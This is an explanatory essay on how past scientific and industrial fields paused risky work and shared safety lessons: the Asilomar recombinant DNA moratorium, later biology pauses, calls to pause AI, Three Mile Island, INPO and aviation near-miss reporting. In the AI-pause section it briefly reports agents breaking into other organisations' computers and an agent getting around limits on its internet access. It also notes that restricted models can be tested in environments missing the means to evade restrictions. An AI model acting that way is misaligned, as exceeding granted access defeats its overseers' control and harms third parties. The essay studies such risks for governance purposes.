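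Complete secrecy is hardest to justify, but it may be right for a result that would make a catastrophic attack much easier and that few others could find soon. Physicists looked for ways to make secrecy fairer to researchers. Szilard suggested extra pay for young researchers who couldn't publish, since they needed papers to make their names, and Breit planned to preserve the original dates of withheld papers. A laboratory could do both, and could ask an outside reviewer to decide each year whether the reasons for secrecy still hold. If the reviewer never releases anything, or the laboratory mostly withholds results that embarrass it, the secrecy is probably protecting the laboratory more than the public.

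## Pausing research and writing its rules

A pause can stop a dangerous experiment before anyone does it, whereas secrecy only limits who learns from it afterward. Whoever calls for a pause has to say which work should stop and what would allow it to start again. Somebody then has to write rules for the work and revise them as people learn more about the danger. The usual model is the moratorium (an agreed, temporary halt) that biologists placed on some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, and the meeting at Asilomar, California, that ended it. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, scientists had not tried to police themselves this way since the fission physicists of 1939.

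### How the moratorium began

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He wanted to know whether the virus could carry genes into animal cells. He also planned to put the hybrid DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. When his student Janet Mertz described this at a workshop in June, her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. If SV40 could also cause cancer in people, a gut bacterium might spread it.

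Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, gives a detailed account of what happened next. Donald Fredrickson was partly writing about his own work, since he was director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, when it issued its rules on recombinant DNA. Berg asked other scientists for their opinions, and that autumn he postponed the step involving *E. coli*. He carried on with the rest. Cobb (2025) points out in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* that this was the part that really interested Berg. That work helped him win a Nobel Prize in 1980.

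Joining DNA then became much easier. Researchers in Herbert Boyer's laboratory in San Francisco isolated an enzyme that cuts DNA at particular points, and Mertz found that the cut ends stick to any other DNA cut with the same enzyme. Boyer and Stanley Cohen of Stanford used the enzyme to join two plasmids, small rings of bacterial DNA, that carried resistance to different antibiotics. In June 1973 Boyer described the work at a Gordon Conference, one of a series of informal scientific meetings, and somebody called out, "Now we can combine any DNA."

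Two researchers from Cambridge, England, asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to make time for a discussion of the hazards. They got about half an hour on the last morning. The scientists who hadn't yet left voted to send the National Academy of Sciences a letter asking it to set up a committee, and to publish the letter. The Academy chose Berg to lead the committee. He invited a few colleagues to a one-day meeting in April 1974, where Norton Zinder said that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do these experiments.

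In July they did. Berg's committee asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment:

- giving bacteria genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins that they did not already have;
- joining DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA.

Scientists could still join other animal DNA to plasmids, but the committee asked them to think carefully first. It also asked the NIH to set up an advisory group to write guidelines, and called an international meeting for early 1975. Boyer and Cohen signed the letter too, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, although they had more to lose from a pause than almost anyone.

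These terms were good because most research could continue, a biologist could tell whether a planned experiment was on the list, and everyone knew when they could argue for ending the pause. Grace notes that the committee kept the list short partly to make people more likely to accept it. Even so, a printing error in *Nature* caused trouble. A missing word made it look as if the committee had banned research that Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on gut infections, had been doing for years. He wrote to the journal to complain that the statement was pompous.

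### Four days at Asilomar

About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met on 24 February 1975. Sixteen journalists attended on the condition that they publish nothing until the meeting ended. On the second day, a working group proposed detailed restrictions on experiments with plasmids. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate, feared the restrictions would become law. Anderson asked which members of the group had handled bacteria that cause epidemics, and they admitted they had too little experience. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted to end the pause without such restrictions.

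Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, did the most to find a way forward by promoting biological containment, which means weakening the bacteria and viruses used in experiments so that they die if they escape. That night several specialists stayed up designing a safer virus for carrying genes. The working group on animal viruses had recommended only existing precautions, over the objections of one member, Andrew Lewis, who wanted to wait for safer carriers. A day later the group endorsed biological containment as well.

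On the third evening a law professor, Roger Dworkin, explained what might happen in court if an experiment hurt somebody. His talk frightened the scientists into wanting an agreement, and the organisers spent the night writing one. Grace reports that the organisers had hoped to avoid a vote because they expected to lose it, but Brenner asked for one the next morning. The participants overwhelmingly agreed that work should resume with appropriate safeguards. Four or five people opposed the final statement, including Cohen, who protested that he hadn't seen the wording. The organisers edited it again afterwards, which annoyed some of those who had voted for it.

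### Containment by degrees

The participants wanted stricter precautions for riskier experiments, and thought a few experiments should not be done yet. An NIH committee adopted their statement as interim rules the next day. In June 1976 the NIH issued full guidelines, which combined physical barriers with weakened organisms.

| Level | What it required |
|---|---|
| P1 | Ordinary good laboratory practice |
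| P2 | Limited access and more care to avoid airborne droplets |
| P3 | Safety cabinets, and air pressure that keeps air from flowing out of the room |
| P4 | Sealed cabinets, airlocks, showers and treatment of all waste |
| EK1 | A standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* |
| EK2 | A weakened strain, with no more than one survivor in 100 million under test conditions like those outside |
| EK3 | An EK2 strain that had also passed tests in animals |

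Researchers could partly trade one kind of protection for the other. To put random pieces of primate DNA into *E. coli*, for instance, they generally needed either P4 with an EK2 strain or P3 with an EK3 strain. Neither kind of protection was meant to be perfect on its own. A litre of dense culture holds about a trillion bacteria, so even at the EK2 limit some 10,000 could survive a spill.

The NIH made the guidelines a condition of its grants. Since it paid for most of the research, nearly every academic biologist had to follow them. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) reports that private companies complied voluntarily. Grace found that companies followed the rules more rigorously than most universities did. The companies had more money for safety and strong incentives to comply.

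The public questioned the scientists' verdict. On the day the NIH issued the guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a televised debate on banning the research at Harvard and MIT altogether, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015). The city temporarily stopped some of the work and set up a review board of mostly non-scientists.

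The pause had lasted about seven months, but the NIH did not substantially relax the rules until the end of 1978. By then specialists had concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. Because the strict rules still applied that September, a Harvard team had to travel to a high-security laboratory in England to try to clone the human insulin gene, and came back with rat insulin DNA by mistake. A rival team working with a new company, Genentech, built its insulin gene from chemicals, which freed it from the strictest rules, and succeeded first. The NIH later extended the guidelines to synthetic DNA.

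By the 1990s most recombinant DNA experiments needed no special permission, and pupils did some of them at school. The original rules allowed for this. They set precautions high at first and were expected to be reviewed every year, so relaxing a rule did not mean admitting it had been a mistake.

### Grace's comparison with AI

Grace tested Asilomar against the six features that AI Impacts had also used, which supposedly make AI safety work unlikely to succeed.

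| Feature | Recombinant DNA, 1975 | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | New organisms, but familiar harms and remedies | Less familiar, for example rule by machines |
| Low scientific concern | No: leading biologists organised the response | True in 2015, much less so now |
| Complex prediction | Yes, with arguments from several disciplines | Yes |
| Specific remedy | Mostly, though better laboratory safety was useful anyway | Mixed |
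| Little feedback | Yes: nobody could recall an escaped organism | Yes |
| Early action | No: the experiments were already possible | True in 2015, much less so now |

AI researchers who argue about loss of control are in a similar position to biologists in 1975, who had almost no data on the risks of artificial organisms. Some biologists reasoned from natural selection that such organisms would be too weak to spread, while others imagined what might happen if everyone's gut bacteria changed. Most of them lacked the expertise in epidemics that the question required.

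The largest difference was timing. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told Grace that the participants spent little time on dangers five or more years away. She found no sign that anyone had worked on the problem long in advance, so Asilomar is not evidence that early preparation succeeds. This difference and the one about scientific concern have both narrowed since 2015. Asilomar is therefore a better comparison for today's companies, which must decide what to do about models they are already training, than it was for the small field Grace was writing for.

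Grace also noticed that the biologists acted on risks they thought improbable and could not measure. But they had in mind specific experiments that anyone with the right enzyme could do the next week. People may be more willing to pause over a specific danger than a general one, which would explain why AI companies ignored a general appeal to pause in 2023 but stopped some of their own training in 2026, after their agents had broken into other organisations' computers.

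### What an imaginary danger can't test

Grace writes that the dangers the participants set out to prevent "appear to have been close to non-existent". Imperiale and Casadevall also think the fears were greatly overstated. Scientists have since done hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments without a known injury to public health, and no gut bacterium has spread cancer. Related work has produced unpleasant surprises, such as an altered mousepox virus that was deadlier than its makers expected.

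The pause could still have been reasonable. Berg told Grace that the committee thought the experiments probably had little or no risk, but that nobody could say the risk was zero. A short delay can be worthwhile in that situation, just as fire insurance can be worth buying for a house that never burns. Experts still disagree about whether the biologists should have known better at the time.

It does mean that nobody knows whether the precautions would have worked. In Grace's simple example, organisms escape about once a month and better precautions halve the rate. If the organisms cause stomach aches, people have half as many. If the first escape destroys civilisation, the precautions delay that by about a month. To have a 90% chance of getting through ten years without an escape, laboratories would need to cut the rate to about one in 95 years, which is more than a thousand times lower.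 Graded containment is a sensible way to manage accidents that people can survive, but for a disaster that can happen only once, developers need to know how much precautions reduce the risk, not just whether they do.

One precaution, disabling *E. coli* so that it would starve outside the laboratory, was weaker than people thought. Biologists removed a gene the bacterium needed to make a nutrient, then supplied that nutrient in the laboratory. Decades later, the geneticist George Church and his colleagues broke open wild *E. coli* next to the disabled kind, and the disabled bacteria survived on what spilled out. Sewers and intestines are full of wild *E. coli*, so an escaped bacterium could find the nutrient there. An AI developer can make the same mistake by testing a restricted model in an environment that lacks the things it could use to get around the restriction.

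The biologists also never had to extend the pause. They stopped for seven months with a meeting already planned, and the evidence got more reassuring. We don't know whether they would have kept a promising technology on hold for ten years while the evidence got worse. Grace doubts that a shared feeling of moderate risk would have been enough, partly because a significant minority believed on principle that nobody should ever restrict science.

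### Self-interest and missing subjects

*A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (Clark, 2025) reports that the historian Luis Campos hears three rival accounts of Asilomar. In one, scientists governed themselves responsibly. In another, they needlessly disrupted their own research, which is close to what Watson came to believe. In the third, a self-serving elite met to escape regulation.

Good evidence supports parts of the third account. Singer wrote in 1976, "We are all trying to stop any interest in legislation". Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed that scientists tended to think their own experiments safe and other people's risky. Pollack said he would probably have explained away his worries if they had affected his own work. A group called Science for the People sent the meeting a letter asking for the moratorium to continue until the public had a say, but the participants never formally discussed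 it.

Defenders reply that hardly anyone else understood the experiments, and that a law would have been difficult to relax. The NIH, by contrast, has changed its guidelines about 30 times. Self-interest clearly did not produce lax rules, since they turned out stricter than the danger required, but it could still have done harm if the danger had been real. When one working group disagreed with the recommendations, the organisers declined to publish its view at length beside their own. The sociologist Sheldon Krimsky suspected that they did not want outsiders to see the disagreement and take over.

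Most participants also didn't know that Stanford and the University of California had applied for a patent on Boyer and Cohen's method in 1974. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, writes that Berg was horrified to discover this a few weeks before the meeting. According to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), he said nothing because the news would have made the scientists look as if they wanted rules only so they could start making money. The patent eventually brought in about $255 million. Berg's silence may have saved the meeting, but it also kept participants from judging whether their colleagues had a financial interest in the result.

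The organisers left biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people off the agenda. Berg and Baltimore told Grace that this was essential to success, since scientists could settle a technical question in four days but not an ethical or military one. They were probably right that they needed a narrow agenda to get the agreement they wanted. But an agreement about accidents doesn't reduce deliberate misuse, which Church now considers the bigger risk. Cobb notes that Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who campaigned against biological weapons and could have explained the threat, was not there.

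### Whether everyone stopped

Berg wrote in 2004 that scientists had universally observed the moratorium, and Grace and Vermeer repeat this. Other accounts say that Soviet scientists were doing recombinant DNA work for weapons at the time, which would contradict Berg's claim if it covers secret laboratories.

Before the meeting, the Soviet Union had begun a secret programme code-named Ferment, and Cobb reports that members of the friendly Soviet delegation were involved in it. At the end of the meeting, one of the delegates said that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community. The programme's scientists later used recombinant DNA techniques to make bacteria resistant to antibiotics, the first type of experiment on Berg's list.

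Nobody has shown publicly that they did such an experiment between July 1974 and February 1975. The question is difficult to settle because, according to a history from the National Defense University, an American military college, the Soviet documents remain classified and outsiders rely on accounts from scientists who worked in the programme's civilian branch, some of whom defected. The safest conclusion is that no scientist who published openly is known to have broken the moratorium, and that nobody could find out what those who didn't were doing.

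Scientists mostly obeyed the later rules, but not always. In 1977 researchers in San Francisco cloned the rat insulin gene with a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. They then destroyed the clones and repeated the work with an approved plasmid.

The 1974 pause is therefore good evidence that reputation can restrain scientists who need to publish. Reputation does little to restrain a government programme that hides its work, or a company that can sell a product without publishing its methods.

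### Later pauses in biology

Flu researchers came closest to repeating the experience. In January 2012, 39 of them, including the leaders of the two teams that had made bird flu spread between ferrets, promised to stop such experiments for 60 days. They extended the pause to about a year, ending it after several governments had written new safety rules. The field was small, and its members could easily tell which experiments the pause covered. But they paused only after the most controversial experiments had been done.

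In October 2014, after accidents with dangerous microbes at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for work likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or easier to catch. It later exempted some projects, and in December 2017 it replaced the pause with a review of each risky proposal. A funder can enforce a pause like this without anyone's agreement, but only on work it pays for, so researchers with other money could continue. The review did not settle the argument over this research, and President Trump ordered another funding pause in May 2025.

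Scientists deliberately followed the Asilomar pattern when they discussed editing human embryos. In both cases, according to *Trust in Science*, informal conversations led to a published appeal and then a conference. Berg and Baltimore signed one of the later appeals, in 2015. He Jiankui still went on to produce the first gene-edited babies. Chinese investigators said he had raised the money himself and avoided supervision, and a court sent him to prison. Neither threat that had worked in the 1970s stopped him, because he didn't depend on a funder who objected and seems to have expected the birth to make his reputation. The disapproval that followed may still have discouraged imitators.

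The appeal against making mirror life is the most useful comparison for people who want to act early. The molecules of living things have a handedness; proteins, for instance, are made of left-handed building blocks. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed, so immune systems and the viruses that kill bacteria might not recognise it. In December 2024 a group of 38 scientists, some of whom had hoped to build mirror cells, recommended that nobody make mirror bacteria without strong evidence that they would be safe. They thought making one would take at least a decade.

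The appeal not to build mirror bacteria addresses a risk well in advance, a feature Grace could not find at Asilomar. Kate Adamala, a member of the group, talks in Connecticut Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* of protecting people from technologies that barely exist. The appeal also covers only whole organisms that can reproduce, so chemists can go on making individual mirror molecules, some of which may be useful as drugs. The pause has required little sacrifice so far because nobody could build a mirror bacterium anyway, and it will face a real test when somebody can.

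Adamala was one of about 300 people who met at Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary. The organisers invited social scientists, activists, artists and many younger researchers, partly in response to complaints about the 1975 meeting. Working groups discussed topics including weapons and the rights of Indigenous peoples, and published 27 "entreaties". Each entreaty needed the support of only about a tenth of those present.

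Bossu (2025), in *The Asilomar 2025 conference, a pipe dream*, criticises the meeting for failing to produce a joint statement. Cobb, who attended, regards the entreaties as a beginning and points out that the 1975 meeting had one narrow question that participants could settle by voting. By inviting a wider range of people, the 2025 organisers corrected a fault of the first meeting, but they also gave up the narrow question that had made agreement possible. A future meeting could invite the same range of people and ask them to decide one question.

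### Calls to pause AI

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, brought AI researchers to the same conference centre. They adopted 23 principles, named after Asilomar, each with the support of at least 90% of those present. One called for developers to cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. But the principles lacked the parts of the original Asilomar effort that had changed what people did in laboratories. None required anyone to stop an experiment, and nobody had the job of enforcing them.

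The institute's open letter of March 2023 was much more specific. It called on all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a way outsiders could verify, and on governments to step in if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No leading developer announced a pause in response, and Musk started an AI company that year.

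Berg's committee had asked colleagues to join its members in giving up experiments that some of them wanted to do. But most people who signed the 2023 letter had no training run to stop. It was also unclear which models the pause would cover, since nobody can be sure how powerful a model will be until they have trained it. Critics added that a pause might only delay progress that developers would then make all at once. If developers normally quadruple their computing each year, they could double it during a six-month pause and start again with a larger jump. This objection is strongest against a pause with nothing planned for its end. The biologists used their pause to design weaker bacteria and write rules.

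AI companies made their own decisions about pausing in 2026. In February, Anthropic dropped a promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. It would now pause only if it had a significant lead over competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. After the summer's break-ins, OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and, as it explains in *Path to Astra*, held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

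OpenAI went further in September, after an agent got around the limits on its internet access. According to the Associated Press, the company said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could use tools, and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved a model it had planned to release in October.

These pauses are better evidence that AI developers can stop than the 2023 letter is, because the companies gave up work they wanted to do. But each company chose what to stop, judged its own safeguards and decided when to resume. Berg's committee at least had to defend its terms to 150 colleagues, several of whom were hostile.

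Dario Amodei tried to get beyond separate decisions in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed evaluators inside companies, coordination across the industry on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries, but Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match that commitment and agreed with the general aim, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry didn't need to slow down. Employees took up the subject in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. An employee can refuse to work on a training run but usually can't stop it, so their letter is closer to the 2023 letter than to Berg's. None of these proposals gave the companies a common list of work to stop or a common test for starting again.

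### Conditions that AI lacks

The biologist Michael Imperiale told Connecticut Public that very few people did this kind of work in 1975, which made it possible to keep it under control. AI partly meets this condition. Few companies can train the most capable models, and their chief executives could all meet in one room. But others are not far behind, and some of them publish their models' weights. If only the leading companies paused, the pause would last only until the others caught up.

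No organisation has the power over AI companies that the NIH had over biologists. The companies raise money from many investors and customers, so an investor who insisted on a pause could be replaced. A government could come closest by licensing large training runs or setting conditions on chip sales. This looked unlikely in the United States in September 2026, when President Trump said, according to CBS News, that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". If courts made developers pay for the damage their models cause, fear of lawsuits might also encourage restraint, as Dworkin's talk did.

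Clear lines are rare, but they can be found. Berg's committee could list experiments by their ingredients, whereas an AI developer may discover a dangerous ability only after training a model. OpenAI's pause in September suggests a way around this problem. The company drew its line at the use of tools, which limited what a model could reach. People can check that without agreeing on how clever the model is. Developers could similarly agree not to let a model change how its successor is trained without human approval.

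Low commercial stakes are the condition AI most obviously lacks. In 1975, recombinant DNA had a pending patent and interested drug companies, but almost no products. Cobb concludes from both Asilomar meetings that a technology should be debated before it is commercialized, and he thinks it is too late for that with AI. This is too pessimistic about particular uses, because companies gave up some revenue in 2026. But the fact that AI is already commercial is a good reason to expect them to resist a long or general halt.

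### Choosing the terms

A company can pause the same day, without anyone's permission, and should if its own safeguards have just failed. The main drawback is that competitors gain ground, so managers will want to resume early. Outsiders should worry if the company never stated its conditions for restarting beforehand, or if it restarts after fixing only what caused the latest incident.

Several companies could agree to pause one kind of work briefly. This option best fits what happened in 1974, and it spreads the burden among them. They would need a narrow list of the work covered, a date for reviewing it and a way to check on one another, such as records of how they use their chips. They might also need a government's assurance that they were not breaking competition law. The pause is failing if companies argue about whether their own projects are on the list, or if the work moves to a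 firm that did not sign.

A halt imposed by a government or a large funder binds even people who disagree with it. It suits work that a few determined people would otherwise continue, but it works poorly when most of the work happens outside the government's control. Officials should publish the reasons for any exemption. The halt will have little practical effect if they exempt almost everyone who asks.

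For most AI research, graded rules are better than a halt. Developers can test weak models freely, isolate stronger ones, and put off a few experiments until they have better containment. The rules should start strict and loosen only when evidence supports it, as the NIH's did. The NIH never had to tighten its rules, but AI developers need to decide in advance what finding would make them do so, and to give that decision to someone who doesn't profit from the research. The system is going wrong if every revision makes the work easier while incidents become more serious.

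An early ban does the least harm when it covers something that nobody can yet build and few people need, such as mirror bacteria. AI researchers who want an early ban should look for an equally narrow target before any company has a product that depends on it. They have chosen a poor target if they can't explain to a sympathetic engineer which projects the ban would still allow.

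## Learning from accidents in nuclear power and aviation

No set of rules prevents every failure, so developers also need to learn from failures. A company can study its own mistakes, but learning from a rival's is harder, because the rival may hide them or may not realise that anyone else needs to know. Nuclear power companies and airlines each set up systems for sharing such lessons after an accident that somebody elsewhere could have warned them about.

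### The stuck valve at Three Mile Island

Early on 28 March 1979, pumps stopped supplying water to the steam generators of a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. Without that water, the steam generators couldn't carry enough heat away from the reactor, so its cooling water grew hotter and the pressure rose. A relief valve opened as designed to reduce the pressure, and the reactor shut down. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open. Cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours while the core was still giving off a lot of heat.

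A light in the control room showed only that the control system had sent a signal to close the valve, but the operators took this to mean that the valve was shut.

Emergency pumps had started automatically and were forcing about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the reactor. The operators judged how much water the reactor held by the level in the pressuriser, a connected tank that regulates pressure. If this tank leaks at the top, its level can rise while the reactor runs short of water. The operators had learned in training not to let the tank fill completely, so they cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. More than 100 alarms went off, the printer that listed them fell more than an hour behind, and some important gauges were on the back of the control panel.

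The top of the core boiled dry, and about half of the core melted. Very little radioactive iodine escaped. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island put the amount at 13 to 17 curies, about 1/500,000 of the amount that stayed in the reactor's cooling system. It expected the accident to cost at least $1 billion. It also found that the core would have survived the stuck valve if the operators had not interfered with the emergency pumps.

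### The warning from Davis-Besse

Eighteen months before the accident at Three Mile Island, operators had made the same mistake at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant that also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor there on 24 September 1977, writes in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that the event began almost exactly like the later one. A relief valve stuck open, the level in the pressuriser rose, and the operators interfered with the emergency pumps. But the reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and after about twenty minutes they closed a second valve, which stopped the leak.

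At least three people then saw the danger. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox wrote to colleagues that the same event at full power would quite possibly have uncovered the core. An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) pointed out in January 1978 that operators were likely to make this error. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company, sent his own analysis to Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC. Neither passed a warning on to the plants. In the Commission's words, the request inside Babcock & Wilcox for clearer instructions to operators "fell between the cracks". The company also hadn't told its customers that relief valves of this kind had stuck open nine times.

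These warnings look more obvious now than they did then, when power companies were sending the NRC thousands of reports a year, most about faults that never mattered. But the engineers only needed to tell other operators what had already happened, not predict an accident, and nobody at the manufacturer or the NRC had made sure that someone did this.

### The Kemeny Commission's findings

The Kemeny Commission, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, investigated the Three Mile Island accident and concluded that the fundamental problems were "people-related" and had less to do with equipment. It blamed the power company, its suppliers and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as well as the operators. Its reasons for the operators' actions, quoted in Physics Today, included poor training, unclear procedures, a badly designed control room and the failure to learn from earlier incidents.

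The operators had scored above the national average in the NRC's licensing examinations, according to Time's *Scathing Look at Nuclear Safety*. The examinations didn't emphasise a basic understanding of the reactor, so a plant could have hired better-than-average operators and still had the accident.

The Commission also criticised the regulator, the NRC, in the section of its overview titled *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. Congress had created the NRC to separate regulation from the promotion of nuclear energy, but some of the old promotional attitude remained, and the agency sometimes put the industry's convenience before safety. It had also made little systematic use of the Rasmussen study, whose figures implied that people should already have expected such an accident. The Commission wanted a single administrator to replace the NRC's five commissioners. President Carter kept the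 five and gave their chairman more power.

In *Assesment of J. Kemeny's Report from Pres. Commission on Accident at TMI*, the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader complained that the Commission had avoided clear answers, and he objected to its sharp division between people and equipment. He had a point about the division, since people had designed the misleading light, approved it and taught operators to trust it. But the Commission was right that replacing the light would not be enough. In *A Warning*, another part of the overview, the Commission worried that many of the technical fixes other investigators were proposing missed the basic problem. A new light would have prevented a repeat of this accident, but it would not have helped the next engineer who tried to pass on a warning.

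### Inspection by other companies

The nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, two months after the Commission reported. INPO's main method is peer evaluation, in which staff from other companies help inspect each plant. In 2011, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies.

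A team of about twenty people inspected each plant every two years. A third were permanent INPO staff, a third were on loan from power companies for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies for that one inspection. They studied the plant's data for two weeks, spent two weeks on site, and watched operators deal with simulated emergencies. INPO shared useful lessons with all its members without naming the plant.

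The team graded the plant from 1, the best, to 5. INPO kept the grades confidential, but once a year its president read them out in a private room to the chief executives of all the nuclear power companies. An executive whose plant received a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant the plant should shut down, and no plant had received one since the late 1980s. At dinner afterwards, INPO publicly congratulated only the plants with a 1.

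INPO's grades affected the companies' finances as well as their pride. The companies insured their plants through an insurer they jointly owned, which charged more for plants with poor grades and would probably have dropped any company that left INPO.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania became the best-known test of this system. In December 1984 INPO found "clear evidence of declining performance" there, according to *Incident Chronology at Peach Bottom Atomic Power Plant*, a record by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. The following year an NRC inspector saw an operator dozing at the controls, but the NRC didn't penalise the plant. INPO kept sending inspectors and letters without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut. The owner, Philadelphia Electric, submitted a plan for reopening it, but a panel of industry executives convened by INPO condemned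 the plan, and several of the company's top managers lost their jobs.

The political scientist Joseph Rees explained INPO's influence in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Industry officials told him that before 1979 each company had behaved like an "island unto itself". Three Mile Island convinced them that the public and the government would punish every company for one company's accident, so each had a reason to care how the others ran their plants. Rees also stressed that INPO depended on the NRC, which could close a plant if persuasion failed. The Peach Bottom case supports both parts of his explanation. The other companies eventually turned against a bad operator, but INPO had been complaining for more than two years before the NRC acted.

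INPO's effect on plant safety is harder to measure. By 2011 the plants had far fewer emergency shutdowns, and workers' collective radiation exposure was about a sixth of what it had been in the 1980s. But the NRC tightened its rules over the same period and companies improved their training, so nobody can separate INPO's contribution from the effects of these changes. More recent praise in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) comes from a chapter that INPO wrote itself, though INPO admits there that the industry is struggling to meet its target of halving serious events.

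The Deepwater Horizon commission noted criticism that some INPO inspections were not rigorous enough, and that the companies being inspected pay for them. The case of the Davis-Besse plant partly supports this criticism. In 2002 workers there found that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the water. INPO had overseen the plant for two decades, but peer evaluation had not prevented the problem. INPO then began special inspections for this kind of leak across the industry, so the lesson spread much faster than the lesson from 1977 had.

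A second worry is that a regulator might leave its work to the industry. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, looked into this in 1991 and found no evidence that the NRC used INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. However, the NRC had sometimes not issued a safety notice when INPO had already sent one.

### Reporting near misses in aviation

Airlines have a different way of sharing lessons, which began with a crash in December 1974. TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its way to land near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a controller's clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain, and United had warned its own pilots but not TWA's.

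In 1975, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a programme for reporting near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the FAA because it could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which knew a lot about aviation and had no power to punish anyone, took over the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System has since received around two million reports from pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew on problems such as misheard instructions, confusing charts, fatigue and aircraft that came too close to each other.

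NASA's analysts remove names and other identifying details, warn the FAA or the industry about urgent hazards, and put the anonymous reports in a public database. Reporters also get limited immunity. The FAA waives a fine or suspension for breaking a rule if:

- the person didn't break it deliberately;
- the event did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person was unfit for the job;
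- the FAA had not found the person in violation during the previous five years;
- the person sent NASA a report within ten days.

These terms encourage people to report honest mistakes without protecting reckless ones. Because the reports are voluntary, they are poor evidence of how often something happens. A rise in reports about one airport may mean that it has become more dangerous or that its pilots have become more willing to report. The reports are better for finding out what can go wrong and why.

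Collecting reports of near misses also does not prevent accidents unless someone acts on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators found more than 15,000 occasions since late 2021 when helicopters and airliners came close to each other there, 85 of them very close. The aviation authorities had the data but had not moved the helicopter route.

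INPO and NASA both promise confidentiality. INPO withholds its reports from the public, so outsiders can't easily check whether the nuclear industry has learnt anything, whereas NASA withholds only the identities of those involved. NASA's approach is better for lessons that many organisations need, but INPO's may be necessary when a report assesses one company's management and can't be made anonymous.

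### Can organisations avoid such accidents?

Both systems are based on the assumption that people can prevent accidents by learning from earlier ones. But the sociologist Charles Perrow, who wrote a paper for the Kemeny Commission, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity means that small failures can combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling means that one failure leads quickly to the next, leaving little time to step in. Nuclear plants have both features. A university is also complex, but a mistake there usually spreads slowly enough for somebody to correct it.

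Perrow thought that no form of organisation could cope with a system that was both complex and fast-moving. Operators need freedom to investigate a puzzling combination of failures, but when a process moves fast they must follow fixed procedures without stopping to think. Extra safety devices may not help because they make the system more complicated. He concluded that countries should give up nuclear power.

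Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that seemed to have avoided Perrow's problem, including air traffic control centres and aircraft carriers. Crews on a carrier follow a strict hierarchy most of the time, but anyone on deck can stop a landing that looks unsafe. Officers praise sailors who report their own mistakes. According to high-reliability theory, as this work became known, organisations can run dangerous technology very safely if leaders put safety first, duplicate important checks, train constantly and let people close to a problem act on it.

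The American navy's submarines are a good example for this side. The Deepwater Horizon commission reports that the navy lost about one submarine every three years to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. In 1963 the *Thresher* sank with 129 people aboard, and within 54 days the navy started a safety programme called SUBSAFE. By 2011 it had not lost a submarine certified under the programme. Managers responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule may choose only from designs that an independent technical authority has approved, and a separate safety authority checks compliance.

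In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against records of American nuclear weapons. The absence of an accidental nuclear war seemed to favour high-reliability theory, but it was a single outcome that luck could also have produced. Sagan therefore looked at near misses and how the military had responded to them.

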